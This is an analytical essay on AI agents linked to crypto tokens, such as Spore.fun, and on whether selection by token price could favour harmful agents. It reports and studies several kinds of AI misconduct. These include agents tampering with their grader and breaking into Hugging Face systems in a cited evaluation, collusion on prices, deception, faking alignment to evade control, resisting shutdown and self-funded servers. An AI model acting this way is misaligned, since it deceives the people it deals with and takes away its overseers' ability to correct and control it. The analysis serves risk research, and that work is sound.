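Speculators want the price of an agent's token to rise, whatever the agent is like. Charles Darwin described something similar as unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without intending to, by keeping the animals they value. But a farmer who keeps the best milkers wants the milk and has to live with the resulting herd. A speculator may dislike the trait she pays for, and she can sell before the agent has any offspring. Selection by price can therefore favor an agent that none of its buyers would have chosen to breed.

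The pressures that made flying safer are also mostly missing. Airline passengers share the risk of a crash, but a token buyer loses nothing when an agent deceives somebody else, and may even profit. Buyers' tastes can't be relied on to keep agents varied either. Dog owners wanted sheepdogs, lapdogs and hunting dogs, whereas speculators all want an agent whose token other people will buy. They may still back very different agents, because a token that resembles its rivals is hard to notice.

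When an agent's token price decides whether it gets copied, its spread depends on whether people believe it. Selection could then favor believable falsehoods, even if no agent wants anything. Boudry's argument that a language model has no stake in deceiving anyone doesn't cover such agents, because it assumes that a model's spread doesn't depend on being believed. The comparison with chess programs has the same weakness, since no chess program gained copies by persuading an audience to fund it. But Boudry's standard for Darwinian deception also requires deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass the deception on. Spore.fun lasted five generations, and nobody measured its agents' honesty.

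It is more reassuring that speculators shape only part of an agent. The companies that make language models retrain them when they misbehave, and most customers prefer obedient ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) adds that language models lack the drives for survival and dominance that evolution gave animals, and take their goals from users' prompts. But an operator who prompts an agent to earn money or be shut down gives it a reason to protect itself, which can substitute for a survival drive.

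### What can a successful agent pass on?

Token markets don't train frontier models, so they mostly influence only an agent's prompt, memory, settings and code. Changes to these can make the agent pushier or more careless but can't add an ability that the model lacks. Selection can work quickly on behavior the model is already capable of. In the arithmetic markets it took only 25 rounds, because the model could already answer briefly or at length. Boudry expects a real desire for dominance to take thousands of generations of blind selection. But a single prompt could be enough to make a model imitate a character with that desire, and Boudry concedes that imitation can be worrying enough.

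Agents' posts might also influence models more slowly, through training data, because companies train new models on text from the web and agents publish a lot of it. Ayrey deliberately trained Truth Terminal on conversations with Claude Opus, so traits can already pass from one model to another this way. But nobody seems to have traced a change in a later model to the posts of token-linked agents.

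Agents' posts are unlikely to have a large general effect on models trained on them, because they make up so little of the training text. If the 17,214 recorded posts by Spore.fun's founding agent average 50 word fragments each, they come to about 860,000 fragments, or one part in 12 million of a training set of 10 trillion. But agents' posts and news about them could still make up much of the training text on a narrow subject, such as how an AI with its own token behaves. Boudry notes that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI. Similarly, a model trained on many posts by pushy crypto agents may become pushy when a prompt tells it that it is a crypto agent.

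The market could shape training in this way only if agents with expensive tokens were overrepresented in the training text. That is plausible, because people quote and report on winners. But the training would affect every agent that used the new model, so it wouldn't help one family of agents outcompete another. Researchers could test for the effect by training two small models on the same data, except with agents' posts removed from one set, and giving both models the same agent's prompt.

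### Two models of AI evolution

Harris uses an endlessly branching tree to model programs that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power each program's descendants get, but not which successors it proposes. Because each successor can be a complete redesign, fitness may not rise from one generation to the next and can even fall toward zero. A family's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the geometric mean over generations of its descendants' average fitness.

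Suppose one family alternates between averaging four copies per member in one generation and a quarter of a copy in the next. Its geometric mean is 1, so it doesn't grow in the long run. A family that averages 1.5 copies in every generation overtakes it, even though the first family has the higher arithmetic mean. By this reasoning, agents built for one spectacular launch could eventually lose to agents with a modest, steady income.

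Harris also considers what happens when fitness is correlated with usefulness to people but doesn't guarantee it. If there is a limit to how much harm a program can do, usefulness settles at the level that goes with the highest fitness. Without such a limit, catastrophes remain possible despite the correlation. Harris leaves communication between programs out of the model and assumes that a program's fitness doesn't depend on which others are running. In a token market, an agent's fitness does depend on the other agents, because they compete for the same buyers.

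Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask when selection would favor AI that helps people. In their model, an aligned AI instance uses some of its resources to serve people, while a self-directed one uses everything to copy itself. Making people better off in general brings no advantage, because rival families of AI share the benefit. But instances of one family run on the same weights and hardware, so they can all fail together. If people then prefer to restore the instances that helped them, alignment works like insurance against such failures.

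A simplified example shows how this works. Let f be the share of a family that is aligned, and suppose that a shared failure occurs in one generation out of five. In a normal generation, each self-directed instance leaves 2 copies and each aligned one leaves 1.6. After a failure, with people's help, each aligned instance leaves a copies and each self-directed one leaves b. Selection favors the value of f that maximizes long-run growth:

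growth = 0.8 ln(2 − 0.4f) + 0.2 ln(b + (a − b)f)

| Copies per aligned instance after a failure (a) | Copies per self-directed instance after a failure (b) | Aligned share that selection favors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general result in Lo and Zhao's model. If people are not accurate enough in choosing what to restore, selection favors having no alignment at all, even though aligned instances still get more help. The same happens once AI systems can restore themselves well enough, however accurate people are.

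Operators and buyers do the restoring for token-linked agents. They would have to favor agents that treated people well over agents that made them money, and be able to tell the two apart. Checking takes effort and everyone else shares the benefit, so Lo and Zhao expect checking to die out unless those who do it gain something extra. Very strong penalties can also backfire by making it more profitable to look aligned or evade control than to comply. But in their model, AI that can't restore itself never drives people to extinction, because its numbers fall as the human population does. Today's token-linked agents are mostly in this position, since they depend on human buyers.

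### How far would the money go?

An agent with enough money could depend less on its operator. In May 2025, Spore.fun's founding agent had $114,072 in its wallet, probably mostly in its own token. If a high-end graphics processor rents for $2 an hour, that would pay for one running continuously for 6.5 years, or a hundred for 24 days. An agent that uses another company's model needs only a small server and usage fees. If these cost $100 a month, the money would last 95 years. At the token's price in late November 2026, the agent's tenth of the token's supply would pay for the graphics processor for only about four months.

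The May 2025 balance would cover about 0.1% of a $100 million training run, so an agent like this can't build a frontier model, but it could easily adjust an existing one. At $2 an hour, a training run like El and Zou's costs at most $4, so the founder could have paid for more than 28,000 such runs. Later agents could therefore afford to pass on altered weights as well as code and settings.

A growing population of agents would need more income. At Pump.fun's creator fee of 0.3%, an agent that costs $100 a month needs about $33,000 of trading in its token every month. A thousand such agents need about $33 million, and a million need about $33 billion. Buyers' attention would probably run out long before the population reached a million, so a very large population would need another source of income, such as paid work or theft.

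### Risks that appear only in groups

Agents that are safe individually can be dangerous together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides group failures into miscoordination (agents with compatible goals get in each other's way), conflict, and collusion (agents cooperate against people's interests). It lists selection pressure among the causes.

Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in breaking into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No token market had selected these agents, but the case shows that hundreds of agents can join in the same misconduct.

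Agents that share a model are more likely to fail at the same time. If a thousand agents each have an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, about ten will fail that day. If the flaw is in the model they all use, there may instead be a 1% chance that all thousand fail at once. Token trading can magnify such a failure. A newly graduated Pump.fun pool holds 85 SOL and 207 million tokens, so an agent that sells 2 million tokens lowers the price by about 2%. If a hundred agents misread the same message and each sells that many, the price falls by 74%.

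Agents can collude without planning it together. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Yingtao Tian (2026) in which a language model wrote strategic advice for two agents in a market, and the agents used the advice to coordinate their prices. In a token market, agents might come to praise one another's coins simply because agents that did so earned more and developers copied them.

### Can people correct the problem in time?

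Suppose that deceptive agents leave 1 + s times as many copies per round as honest ones, and that people remove a share d of the deceptive agents each round. Deceptive agents become relatively more common if:

(1 + s)(1 − d) > 1

If deceptive agents leave 20% more copies than other agents each round, people have to remove about 17% of them each round to keep the balance steady. If deceptive agents leave twice as many copies, people have to remove half each round. With twice as many copies and four rounds between inspections, people have to remove 94% of them at each inspection.

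Selection is slow when a trait starts out rare, which gives people some time to respond. A trait found in one agent in a thousand takes about ten rounds to reach half the population if agents with the trait leave twice as many copies as other agents, and 38 rounds if they leave 20% more. But in a companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), Lo and Zhao find that adaptation speeds up when offspring inherit what their parents learned, and even more when the AI generates and selects variants itself, provided that learning works well enough. Ying and colleagues' bidding agents rewrote their own instructions after a single session, without any agent having to die or reproduce.

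A shared model also makes correction easier, because the company that provides it can change or cut off all the agents at once. Correction is much harder when agents run open models on hardware rented from many suppliers, because no single company can reach them all.

### What would show the risk growing?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether an agent system can evolve by looking for five properties: the system can create new instances, prompts or code persist from one instance to the next, something varies them, some reward selects among them, and the agents have access to tools such as browsers or cloud servers. Spore.fun had all five in some form, yet all its offspring were dead within five months. The checklist can identify systems that might evolve, but it doesn't measure whether they are growing or becoming more harmful.

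The average number of offspring per agent is a better measure of growth, like the average number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. In Spore.fun it was 2 in the first generation, 3 in the second, 0.67 in the third, 0.25 in the fourth and zero in the fifth. If another project's average stayed above 1 for many generations after the novelty had faded, without new money from its founders, that would be a clear warning.

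If false claims, secret coordination or resistance to shutdown became more common in a population selected by price than in a control group where a lottery decides which agents reproduce, selection by price would be making the population more harmful. The risk would also be greater if agents began to pass on altered weights, earned enough elsewhere to stop relying on token buyers, or restarted themselves on new servers after a shutdown.

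Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record how prompts, memories and model versions descend from one another, which would make these comparisons much easier. They would also bar agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own. Automaton, which pays for its own servers, already appears to break this proposed rule.
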